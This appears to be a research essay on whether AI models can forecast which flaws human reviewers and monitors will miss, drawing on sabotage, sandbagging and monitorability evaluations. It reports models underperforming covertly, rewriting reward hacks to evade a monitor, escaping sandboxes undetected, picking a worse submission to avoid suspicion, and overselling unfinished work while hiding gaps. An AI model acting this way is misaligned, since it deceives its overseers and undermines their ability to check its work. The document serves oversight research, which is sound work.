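Demonstrating such a low rate takes many checks. If reviewers check $n$ flaws and catch none, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is below 0.5% only when $0.995^n\le0.05$, which requires about 600 checks. If reviewers catch one flaw, the requirement rises to about 950. At two hours each, 600 checks take 1,200 hours, all on flaws that the model has already predicted reviewers would miss.

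The AUC can also hide how dangerous a forecaster is, because it averages over all the flaws, while a model trying to avoid detection would use only the few it rated least likely to be caught. Suppose a model marks 23 of the 200 outputs as likely to be missed and cannot tell the others apart. If reviewers miss all 23, its AUC is 0.64, almost the same as in the example. Evaluators should also report the catch rate among the flaws each model ranks lowest. Even 23 misses out of 23 would be weak evidence, since the true catch rate for such flaws could still be as high as 12%.

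### Baselines

Suppose the 40 flaws the model marked as hard to catch were all in branches of code that rarely run. Someone could have got the same score without reading any outputs, by applying the rule that reviewers tend to miss such flaws. Evaluators need to compare the model with simple rules like this before they credit it with understanding reviewers.

Flaw type is probably the strongest simple baseline. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, one AI reviewer found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, but neither of the two reviewers found any case where the text reversed a trend in the results. A table of past catch rates by flaw type would have predicted much of what those reviewers noticed.

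Output length is another baseline, because a reviewer with two hours has less time per page for a longer paper. For code, evaluators could record whether the flaw is visible in the lines that changed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes bugs in its team's internal code that were less often visible in the changed lines and more often required specialist knowledge, a wider view of the program or evidence from running it. The paper used logistic regression to estimate how several features at once affected the odds of detection. Evaluators could fit the same kind of model to data on which flaws humans caught, then test whether adding the AI's forecasts improves its predictions for new flaws.

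A third baseline is how often the model itself finds each flaw. To measure this, the evaluators can give each flawed output to fresh copies of the model without naming the flaw. If the model's forecasts closely follow these rates, it may be basing them on its own ability to find flaws rather than on people's.

That assumption would often be wrong. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched whole code repositories for bugs, and the best found only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed. A panel of AI judges rated most of the models' other findings as real bugs. The models found more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers had more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of the code that other programs use. Maintainers don't fix everything they notice, so this is only indirect evidence of what people notice. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*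 (2026) found a similar mismatch in judgments about persuasion. When eight models answered in the first person whether an argument would change their view, their answers agreed only slightly with people's (kappa of 0.08 to 0.18).

Aggarwal shows that a score can be badly misleading without baselines. In one set of tests, a model was supposed to answer questions only if they were answerable and decline the rest. Every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so a program that declined every question containing that word would have scored perfectly. On another measure, Aggarwal set a target score of 42 in advance, then found that declining every question would score 50.

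Beating the baselines matters for judging whether a model understands its checkers. It matters less for safety, because a model with only a table of catch rates by flaw type could still use that table to choose where to underperform. Evaluators should therefore report the model's full score as well as its improvement over the baselines.

### Changing the reviewer or the field

A model that can predict what reviewers will catch should change its forecasts when the reviewer changes. Evaluators could ask the model how likely a reader with only the paper is to find a particular flaw, then ask the same about a reader who has the code and two days to work. If they also collect reviews under both conditions, they can check whether the forecasts move in the right direction and by about the right amount.

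Some changes to the details a model is given should have little effect on its forecasts. If the forecasts jump when the reviewer is described as a professor, the model is probably relying on a stereotype, since academic rank is a poor guide to review quality.

Some checking tools may have effects that the model doesn't predict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a source document. People were faster with relevant passages or AI-written explanations than with the document alone. But the explanations also made them rely more on the generated answers, so they were worse at detecting wrong ones. A model that predicts that every tool helps people catch more errors would get the direction of the effect wrong in such cases.

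Evaluators can test whether the skill carries over to new fields and classes of flaw by leaving some of them entirely out of any examples they give the model, then measuring how far its score drops on them. A model might have learned from published reviews what machine-learning reviewers complain about, but know very little about what epidemiologists miss. The outputs should also be new, so that the model can't have read about their flaws during training.

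### How good could a forecast be?

Because reviewers disagree, even a perfect forecaster can't get a perfect score. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each flaw in one half of a set and a 30% chance of catching each flaw in the other half. A forecaster who knew these rates exactly would still have a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUC of 0.81. An AUC of 0.65 would therefore be almost halfway from guessing (0.5) to the best possible result.

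The evaluators can estimate the best possible Brier score if at least two reviewers check each output. When a flaw's catch rate is $p$, two reviewers disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the best possible Brier score for that flaw is $p(1-p)$. The best possible score is therefore half the rate at which pairs of reviewers disagree. In the example, they disagree 30% of the time, which gives 0.15. A forecaster with information about individual reviewers could do better.

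Human checkers can disagree severely even on a simple task. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students independently checked 198 outputs in which a language model had extracted information from financial reports. One judged 157 fully correct and flagged the other 41, while the second judged 182 fully correct and flagged 16. The model's reported overall accuracy, 73.2%, implies that both students passed 145 outputs. That means only 4 outputs were flagged by both, about the number expected by chance.

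### What a score can miss

A model could deliberately do badly on the test. If it answers "60%" every time, it gets an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. This is much easier than faking an average result on a maths exam, where the model has to plan which questions to fail. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill if it might have a reason to hide it.

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for covert abilities, it thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely. One reason was that scores on some of the tests had changed plausibly from one generation of models to the next, and a score that fitted the trend would be hard to fake. But Anthropic couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because Mythos Preview could probably tell that it was being tested (an ability called *evaluation awareness*) and Anthropic had not trained it specifically for those tasks.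 Evaluators with a new forecasting test could at least run it on older models to establish a trend.

An AUC well below 0.5 can occur without sabotage, even though a model needs information to be wrong that consistently. The price forecasts that Aggarwal studied had an AUC of 0.346 because the models followed recent price movements, which happened to point the wrong way in that period.

A model may also have information that doesn't show up in the numbers it gives. Researchers can look for it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues found probes promising for detecting sandbagging, but a simple use of them failed on some of the behaviours that one team had trained into the models. A probe trained on which errors reviewers caught would itself learn from that data. If it did well, evaluators would know that the relevant information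 was in the model, but not that the model could combine it into a forecast.

Finally, a model might forecast well when asked but never use the skill while working. Published experiments have had mixed results on this. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts to solve programming tasks, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models overestimated their chances, but they chose roughly as a rational, somewhat risk-averse decision-maker with the same forecasts would have.

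Models behaved less sensibly in Aggarwal's experiment, where they acted as analysts and received questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They could answer, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, but 54% when it also included a panel of market indicators. When told to decide first whether the question was knowable, they usually said it wasn't, and answered only 10.2% of the time. With an instruction of similar length to be thorough, they still answered 47.6% of the time, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

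The two experiments' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked for the relevant forecast as part of each decision, while Aggarwal's models seldom made the relevant judgment unless told to. A model writing a research paper is usually in the same position as Aggarwal's models, because nobody asks it to estimate what the reviewers will notice.

To measure whether a model uses its forecasts of what reviewers will catch, evaluators need a task that rewards accurate forecasts without asking for them. They could give the model finished outputs with the flaws marked and let it assign a limited number of second reviews so that people find as many flaws as possible. The best choices would mostly be outputs with flaws that one reviewer is likely to miss and another has a fair chance of catching. If a model forecasts well when asked but assigns the reviews no better than at random, it isn't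 applying what it knows. Because the task is to help people find flaws, a good result would not show a propensity to use the skill against overseers. Experiments that change only the checker can provide more direct evidence on that propensity.

### What elicitation can and cannot fix

A model may score poorly just because the evaluators asked it for forecasts badly. They can try several prompts, average repeated forecasts, ask the model to compare pairs of flaws, or show it examples of flaws that reviewers caught and missed. Li and colleagues did not show their models examples of real students' mistakes or train them on students' answers, so the weak correlations they found for exam questions may understate what models could do with such help.

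Feedback seems to improve the overall level of a model's forecasts more than how they rank tasks. Barkan and colleagues let models see how their earlier contracts had turned out. Several became less overconfident and made more money, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, but their ability to tell which tasks they would solve improved only slightly. If the same is true of forecasts about reviewers, a model given a record of which flaws reviewers caught would learn what share they miss, say 40%, before it learned to predict which ones.

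Training is a stronger option. Evaluators can score every forecast once reviewers finish, so forecasting is a checkable task in the sense of *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, and training might improve even a model that is holding back. In the models that Taylor and colleagues studied, prompting did not reliably draw out full ability, but training on one correct demonstration did. Forecasting has no equally clear demonstration, because a reviewer catching one error is compatible with a forecast of 30% or 90%. Training would therefore probably need hundreds of outcomes.

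With that much data, it is hard to tell whether training has revealed the skill or taught it, as it taught small text models to predict exam difficulty. Anthropic had a similar worry about its tests of whether models can keep secrets. It thought that training directly against a monitor would produce unrealistically good performance. The score after training is best read as an estimate of what the model could achieve with the same data. That estimate is still useful, because a model that forecasts poorly even after hundreds of examples is unlikely to have been hiding much skill, unless it also resisted the training.

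Even the best elicitation can't help a model predict the part of a reviewer's behaviour that is luck, or give it facts about a reviewer whom nobody has described. It also can't reduce the 600 checks needed to show that a catch rate is below 0.5%, or make a model use its forecasts while it works.

### Handling the flawed outputs and reviewer data

A list of research flaws with the share of reviewers who missed each one shows what people overlook, which also makes it ideal for training a model in the skill the test is meant to detect. Publishing catch rates for broad classes of flaw would help journals and developers improve their checks, but evaluators should share the individual flaws and reviews only with people who need them. If evaluators train a model to predict which flaws reviewers will catch, they should restrict access to that model too.

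Keeping the material private also protects the test, since a model that had seen the answers in training would score well without having the skill. Anthropic keeps public test sets out of its training data with *canary strings*, distinctive pieces of text that developers can search for and filter out. They work only if every copy includes the string and every developer filters for it. Anthropic also keeps its broadest checks, including audits and monitoring, separate from the data it uses to fix problems and from the smaller tests it uses to judge those fixes. Evaluators could reserve some flaws and reviewers for a final test, and use others to write prompts and train models.

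The flawed papers need clear labels so that nobody cites them or builds on their results. Reviewers also need protection, because a record of what a named reviewer tends to miss could damage that person's career and would give a model information about an individual checker that it normally lacks. The evaluators can store reviews under codes, keep the list of names elsewhere, and publish results only for groups.

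## What have tests of frontier models found?

There is no direct test of whether AI models can predict which research outputs human overseers can verify. The closest evidence comes from related abilities that researchers have tested since early 2025 in frontier models, the most capable models of their time. These include doing poor work on request without arousing suspicion, performing at a chosen level, and recognising when a forbidden action would go unnoticed.

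In nearly all of these tests, the checker is a *monitor*, a second AI model that reads a record of the first model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags anything suspicious. A monitor can miss things that a person would find obvious, so a model that gets past one wouldn't necessarily fool a person. Most of the tests also instruct the model to misbehave, so they measure its ability but provide little evidence about its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do without being asked.

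### Poor work on request

In the experiments that Gasteiger described in early 2025, researchers told Claude models to do worse than they could on 16 machine-learning tasks without making it obvious. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, read the record of each run and scored it from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness. It didn't see how well the finished work performed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could lower its performance when told to, but the monitor then rated it as much more suspicious. When shown one example of a successful attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its performance to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's normal level, and the monitor rated it as about as suspicious as Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing its best.

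That example gave the model information about the monitor, because the researchers had picked it from runs that the monitor rated as fairly unsuspicious. Gasteiger suggests this may be why such examples helped more than other kinds. Repeated revision also gave the team an advantage. In his March 2025 talk, Gasteiger said they had revised the instructions for underperforming many times and the monitor's only a few times.

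Some versions of the experiment gave the model a private space for planning, and the researchers deleted its contents before the monitor read the record. In one published example, Claude used it to list what it thought its supervisors would catch, such as crashes, badly mishandled data and direct tampering with the predictions. The list is a crude forecast of verifiability, without probabilities. It may be more accurate for people than for the monitor Claude faced, since the monitor often missed underperformance that Gasteiger considered quite obvious in the code.

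Gasteiger judged that people would recognise the sandbagging often enough, and he is probably right about many of the runs, but his team knew which ones to suspect. The code-review experiments with and without warnings suggest that an overseer reading the same code without that knowledge would be less likely to recognise it.

Gasteiger also thought that models could not yet selectively underperform on research that is hard to oversee. This is his most relevant claim about verifiability prediction, but the experiments didn't test it. The model was told to underperform on whatever task it had, so it never had to choose which tasks to underperform on.

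Even an unreliable monitor could be useful in training. When the researchers mixed sandbagged runs with normal ones and had a monitor choose the best of five, it chose a normal run about 1.5 to 3 times as often as chance would. If one run in ten is normal, chance gives 10%, so the monitor would choose a normal run 15% to 30% of the time. A perfect monitor would manage

$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

because many groups of five would contain no normal run at all. The team also tried two of the scoring models that Anthropic had used to train earlier versions of Claude. One favoured normal runs and the other didn't, and Gasteiger thinks the successful one worked by coincidence.

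A preliminary experiment came closer to the decisions people make about research. AI judges predicted which of two solutions to a task would score higher, using the code and a written justification for each, without running the code. When a Claude model wrote the justifications to mislead them, the judges became much less accurate, especially the weaker ones. Because no humans judged the solutions, the experiment doesn't show how easily the same justifications would mislead a researcher who knows the field.

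### Subtlety and control

Anthropic (2025) later repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4, for its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which the independent evaluator METR reviewed. Opus 4 was about as good at subtly underperforming as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its runs were generally either adequate work or sabotaged so obviously that the monitor caught enough of them.

A model that understood the monitor well and could control its own performance should have produced more work between those extremes. The result doesn't show whether Opus 4 misjudged what the monitor would notice, or judged correctly but couldn't make its work only slightly worse. Anthropic found it difficult to balance effective and subtle sabotage. It was also not very confident that it had brought out the model's full ability, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the results.

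Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 could take a forbidden action rarely enough to escape occasional spot checks, but often enough to succeed at least once. The model did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use, but was somewhat competent when the cases that would be monitored differed obviously from those that wouldn't. So Opus 4 could apparently use a clear cue about whether anyone would look, which is much easier than estimating what a reviewer would find.

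A third test, SHADE-Arena, gave the model an ordinary job and a harmful side job that it had to complete without getting caught. Opus 4 couldn't stop mentioning the side job in its written reasoning, which made it easy for a checker who read that reasoning to catch. A journal reviewer sees only the paper, so the same slip might not matter in peer review.

Another 2025 study, *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, suggests that AI agents may be able to control the quality of their work. It tested agents on MLE-Bench, a collection of realistic machine-learning tasks. The agents could sandbag, lowering their performance to targets the researchers had set below their real ability. Monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but had more difficulty detecting sandbagging. Combining the judgements of several monitors worked well, though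 perhaps not well enough for high-stakes uses.

To hit a target, an agent needs a good estimate of how well its current solution performs. On many machine-learning tasks, it can get one by testing the solution on held-out data, without knowing anything about people. The researchers also gave the agent its target, whereas a model acting on its own would have to guess what standard its overseers expect. That guess is closer to predicting what overseers can verify, because they will find mediocre work suspicious only if they expected better.

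The two 2025 results are compatible. An agent may be able to score close to a stated target but still be unable to lower its performance without looking suspicious to a monitor that reads the whole record. An agent may also have more trouble telling how close it is to the target when its work is graded by a rubric.

### Acting only when confident

Anthropic came closest to testing this skill in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It used SHADE-Arena and a private test suite called Minimal-LinuxBench, which it believes better represents how its own staff use the model. In a variant of both, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to be careful and to attempt a side task only when it was confident of completing it undetected, so success depended partly on how well the model judged when it could do that.

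With the prompt that worked best, Mythos Preview attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded undetected in about 35% of its attempts. *shade arena*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published test results for the model, lists the usual success rate for the suite as 5.4%.

On the face of it, the model chose well, since very few tasks can have been that easy. If more than about

$$\frac{5.4\%}{35\%}\approx 15\%$$

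of the tasks had a success rate of 35% or higher, those tasks alone would have pushed the average above 5.4%. A model choosing one task at random would therefore have had at most a 15% chance of landing on such an easy one. (This assumes that the 5.4% covers attempts at every task, and that the instruction to be careful didn't raise the success rate in itself.)

But the 35% came from the best of several prompts. If there had been five, and the model had chosen one task at random with each, the chance that it picked an easy task at least once would be up to $1-0.85^5$, or 56%. Anthropic suggested that the result might be a coincidence, or that the chance of success might be easier to judge in SHADE-Arena.

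On Minimal-LinuxBench, the same prompt also made the model attempt fewer tasks, but its success rate on those tasks fell, which supports the sceptical reading. If the model's confidence had carried useful information about the monitor, the attempts it chose to make should have succeeded more often than average. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not reliably pick good opportunities for covert action, but noted that neither suite closely matches the judgements a model would need to undermine research.

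Even the successful choice was a poor bet. If the model had been caught in every failed attempt, the catch rate would have been 65%. By the earlier break-even rule, acting would then be worthwhile only if the loss from getting caught were less than about 54% of the gain from success. In some failed attempts the model probably just didn't complete the side job, so the real catch rate may have been lower, but it would have to be far lower to approach 1%.

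The test differs from predicting human verification in other ways. The monitor was software, and the model had to hide a side task rather than a flaw in its main task. The side task was also written into the prompt, which may have made it harder for the model to avoid mentioning it. Nobody asked the model for probabilities, so its calibration is unknown. A model might also have picked out the easiest side task because it was the simplest to carry out, without considering what the monitor would notice.

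### The value of feedback

Another experiment in the same risk assessment shows how much a model can gain from seeing its checker's reactions. During training, Anthropic uses a monitor to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task well. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught, so that the monitor would be less likely to catch it.

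| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| One rewrite, no feedback | Detection fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the level that marks a severe issue |
| Up to 50 rewrites, with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds | About 40% of the hacks fell below that level |

Without feedback, Mythos Preview had to predict what the monitor would flag, and its predictions helped somewhat. With feedback, it could use trial and error, which requires much less understanding. Anthropic doesn't train its models against this monitor and considers the version with feedback an unrealistically hard test of it.

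The result without feedback is more relevant to human reviewers, because they rarely review fifty versions of the same work and explain their thinking each time. They would also remember the earlier versions and might wonder why the work kept changing. Human reviewers do give feedback in referee reports and comments on code, however, and a researcher who corrects a model's drafts all day supplies some of the same information.

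Anthropic also tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Mythos Preview was worse at this than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and in the more realistic settings all the models' rates fell to zero. Anthropic reviewed many of the transcripts and thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview was deliberately failing. A model would need something like this ability to deliberately underperform on a small share of its tasks and keep that share steady across separate runs. It could instead use features of the tasks to decide where to underperform, but then it would depend even more on judging the tasks correctly.

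### A worse answer that looked better

In a case from April 2026, Mythos Preview had not been told to deceive anyone. It was taking a test of its AI research ability and had several submissions to choose from, all with unfairly high scores. Anthropic found that it deliberately chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

Here the model predicted that an extremely high score would attract an overseer's attention, so it handed in a worse result than it could have. Both steps are part of selective underperformance. But the prediction was about a single conspicuous number, and many people would have guessed the same. The model didn't have to predict which flaws a reader of the code would notice. It was also trying to hide an unfair advantage in a test, not to spoil the research.

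Anthropic's check for sandbagging noted one exception, a single transcript, which can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. However, the company was less confident than with earlier models that sandbagging had not distorted its results. In ordinary use, its automated checks found dishonesty about excessive actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, a figure that includes only what the software caught.

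An outside partner of Anthropic's tested propensity by placing an early version of Mythos Preview in the middle of an AI research project whose earlier steps already contained small acts of undermining. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue them. Because the test supplied the bad behaviour, it measures willingness to continue it more than any tendency to start. It also doesn't show whether the model had any idea how visible those acts would be.

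Anthropic expects that its researchers would notice sandbagging frequent and severe enough to do real damage to safety research, because they pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. It bases this on experience rather than a test. It accepts that rare, minor underperformance might go unnoticed because it would look like innocent error. Nobody has measured how frequent or severe underperformance must be before the researchers would notice it.

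### The claim about covert abilities

In August 2026, Anthropic published a longer risk report, covering events up to July 15, on Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that they are poor at complex reasoning that they don't write down, keeping a subject out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act.

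Choosing when to act is the ability closest to predicting verifiability. The other abilities also matter, since anyone who reads a model's reasoning would still catch a model that forecasts perfectly but writes down its plan. However, weakness in these other abilities isn't evidence that a model forecasts badly, because a model could be very bad at hiding its plans and still be very good at predicting what tired reviewers overlook.

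Anthropic acknowledged that its claim about covert capabilities might be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence. He argues that most of it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as such.

He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it expects. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, though nothing suggests that the models were hiding it. If overseers can miss something that large when nobody is hiding it, they may catch fewer small flaws in research than they think, and a model that assumed they were vigilant would overestimate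 how many they catch.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the change does not indicate that Anthropic found models better at predicting their overseers.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness can distort all of these results, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual or hide its abilities. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described the evaluation awareness of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as a warning sign. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in November 2026, OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading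 monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If it mistook them all for real work, evaluators could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. Evaluators rarely know how many tests a model has recognised, because it may not mention recognising them.

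For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to remove the problem by suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and then measured its behaviour again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is moderately reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaves badly only when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic also did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

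Anthropic relied more heavily on monitoring the model while its staff used it for real work. A model is less likely to classify real work as a test, but such work is less varied than a set of deliberately difficult scenarios and may never present the temptation evaluators worry about.

Evaluation awareness is related to verifiability prediction but is a much cruder skill. A model that recognises a test can guess that somebody will examine its output closely. In the earlier formula for the chance that a flaw is caught, this helps it estimate $\Pr(c,b)$, which covers who will check and how thoroughly. Recognising a test does not help it estimate $p(f,o,c,b)$, the chance that a particular person notices a particular flaw, and most research outputs are not tests. Evaluation awareness could even mislead a model into assuming that nobody checks work outside tests, when the user might rerun the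 code.

### Monitors lose ground

On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. *Monitorability* is the extent to which overseers can catch a model when it does something undesirable. The Institute had been measuring the properties that monitorability depends on in its pre-release tests of frontier models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

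凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

This undermines part of Anthropic's earlier case. Its 2025 and April 2026 assessments relied heavily on the idea that a model would have to plan anything complicated in writing, where a monitor could read it. Even in April, Anthropic accepted that subtle sandbagging might not require much step-by-step reasoning. A guess such as "this reviewer won't open the code" seems simpler than a 40-minute competition problem, though the time a student needs is only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for a model. If models can make such guesses without writing them down, evaluators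 can't rule them out just because the written reasoning never mentions reviewers.

The Institute also asked models to leave specified subjects out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measures ability, because the researchers explicitly told the models to omit the subjects. According to 凤凰网科技, the study gives no figures for how often models do this in actual use.

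In the test most similar to Anthropic's, models tried to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can access and do. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model in the study, which the Institute calls DERWENT without naming its developer.

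The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, and those made up 64% of the total. As a share of all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about

$$0.36\times 0.45\approx 16\%$$

The 45% estimates Mythos 5.2's ability in the runs where it tried. It might have done better or worse in the runs it refused, so 45% isn't necessarily its overall success rate. The refusals suggest how willing it is to attempt the task, at least under those instructions. They are more notable because the Institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

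Mythos 5.2's 45% can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 35% because the tasks and monitors were different, and Mythos Preview had selected a single task it was confident about. The sandbox figures also don't show whether Mythos 5.2 anticipated what the monitor would flag or just became better at the technical work. When an escape required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly all of them.

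These tests don't measure what people notice. A person reading a paper doesn't depend on the author's written reasoning, so a model gets no advantage over that reader by not writing its reasoning out. The trend matters more for an overseer who relies on AI to search long logs.

In the Institute's study, models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. To do this, a model only has to know or guess whether a monitor is present. If it also predicted what a human checker could verify and acted on that prediction, its code should get worse when it expects a reviewer to see only the paper.

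## Is weaker work on hard-to-check tasks a sign of the skill?

People who use AI models for research often find that the work is worse where it is harder to check. A model would produce this pattern if it predicted what its overseers could verify and put less effort into the rest. A model that made no predictions about its overseers would also produce it if hard-to-check tasks were harder to do, or if training had reinforced poor work on them.

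### What Greenblatt saw

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and reported that they had finished when they hadn't. He gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, and told it to be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Anthropic has since released newer models.

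The model typically skipped the trickier parts, where nobody could see at a glance whether it had done them. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the unchanged code. In its summary, the model presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

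When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it hadn't. He got similar admissions in other cases. He once had models build a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, and the first version gave away an intermediate answer in the question itself. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a tidy sample without mentioning the problem, but it named the problem immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

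Greenblatt is less confident about another pattern, the models' tendency to avoid end-to-end tests, which try out a whole program as a user would. The models mostly ran narrow tests of single functions instead, which they were likely to pass. He guesses that failed tests were associated with low scores in training, but he also thinks the models may just have poor judgement about testing.

These are one experienced user's impressions, combined with what others told him. He used the models in an unusual way, often giving them very difficult tasks that were hard to check and letting them run for a long time without supervision. He expects the problems to be less common in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. On some kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but he isn't sure how widely that applies.

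Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt attributes this mainly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which grew from 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to a million. The models usually began to cut corners after using much of that space. Running out of space could make a model stop early regardless of what its overseers can check.

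### Habit or sabotage?

Greenblatt calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it is a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, caused mainly by how developers score hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He doesn't think it is intentional sabotage or reflects a coherent hidden goal.

He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year (by April 2027), and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for these models. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be little easier than doing the work.

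In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company who had sometimes called current models "pretty aligned" accepted most of this account. The employee said that models follow rules of thumb that serve them well on easily verified tasks and make only a superficial effort on the rest. But the employee also said that models weren't doing some things many people had expected from models this capable, such as strategically subverting oversight, and that they generally admitted mistakes when asked.

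Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less sure that models never think strategically about their training. He believed that some OpenAI models had tried fairly hard to work out what the grader wanted, though not always competently. Working this out is close to verifiability prediction, since a model that learns what a grader rewards also learns something about what the grader overlooks.

Another commenter pointed to an exception in Anthropic's published tests, where a model didn't readily admit a failure. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started one of its subtasks. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it. Discouraging a check suggests that the model had some idea of what the check would reveal. However, the tests covered several versions of the model, and the company employee believes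 that the final one no longer conceals its mistakes.

Newer models seem to have improved somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 came out shortly after Greenblatt's post, and commenters noted that Anthropic claimed progress on many of the behaviours he had described. One commenter who had used the model agreed, especially about unfinished work. At least a month before the post, the same person had heard from a supplier of Anthropic's training tasks that Anthropic had introduced new rules to prevent some of these behaviours. If those rules led to the improvement, the behaviours were largely caused by training, but a private conversation and one user's impressions are weak evidence.

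Greenblatt hadn't used Mythos Preview, but he guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better. On impossible tasks, the model still cheated about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

### Four explanations

Difficulty alone might explain the weaker work. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were hard to check, but they were also the parts it was most likely to get wrong, so we can't tell from Greenblatt's observations which of these led it to skip them. If only difficulty matters, a model should do equally poor work on a task that is just as difficult but easy to check.

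The quick admissions are partial evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because they show that the model could detect that the conversion was incomplete. But spotting a gap is often easier than filling it, so difficulty could still explain the poor work, though not the model's failure to mention it. One commenter found that the bad behaviour clustered after setbacks, when the model seemed to treat a task as impossible, and that praising incremental progress helped surprisingly often. If that is right, the model could have done better on the same task with the same checker.

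Weaker work on hard-to-check tasks may also come from poor training signals. Developers can score a program by running tests, but they have no comparably accurate way to score a conceptual argument or a research plan, so training improves models less at those tasks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that AI systems are especially good at AI research and development, partly because companies push hard for it and partly because it is fairly verifiable. If so, the quality of a model's work depends on how closely the task resembles ones that developers could score well, not on who will check it now. A model would do good work on a familiar kind of coding exercise even if nobody would ever look at the result.

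Imperfect scoring also makes the flaws that remain harder to notice. Suppose a model makes two kinds of flaw equally often, and graders catch 50% of one kind and 8% of the other. Suppose also that each round of training reduces each kind by the share that graders catch. After five rounds, the fractions left are

$$0.5^5\approx 3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92^5\approx 66\%$$

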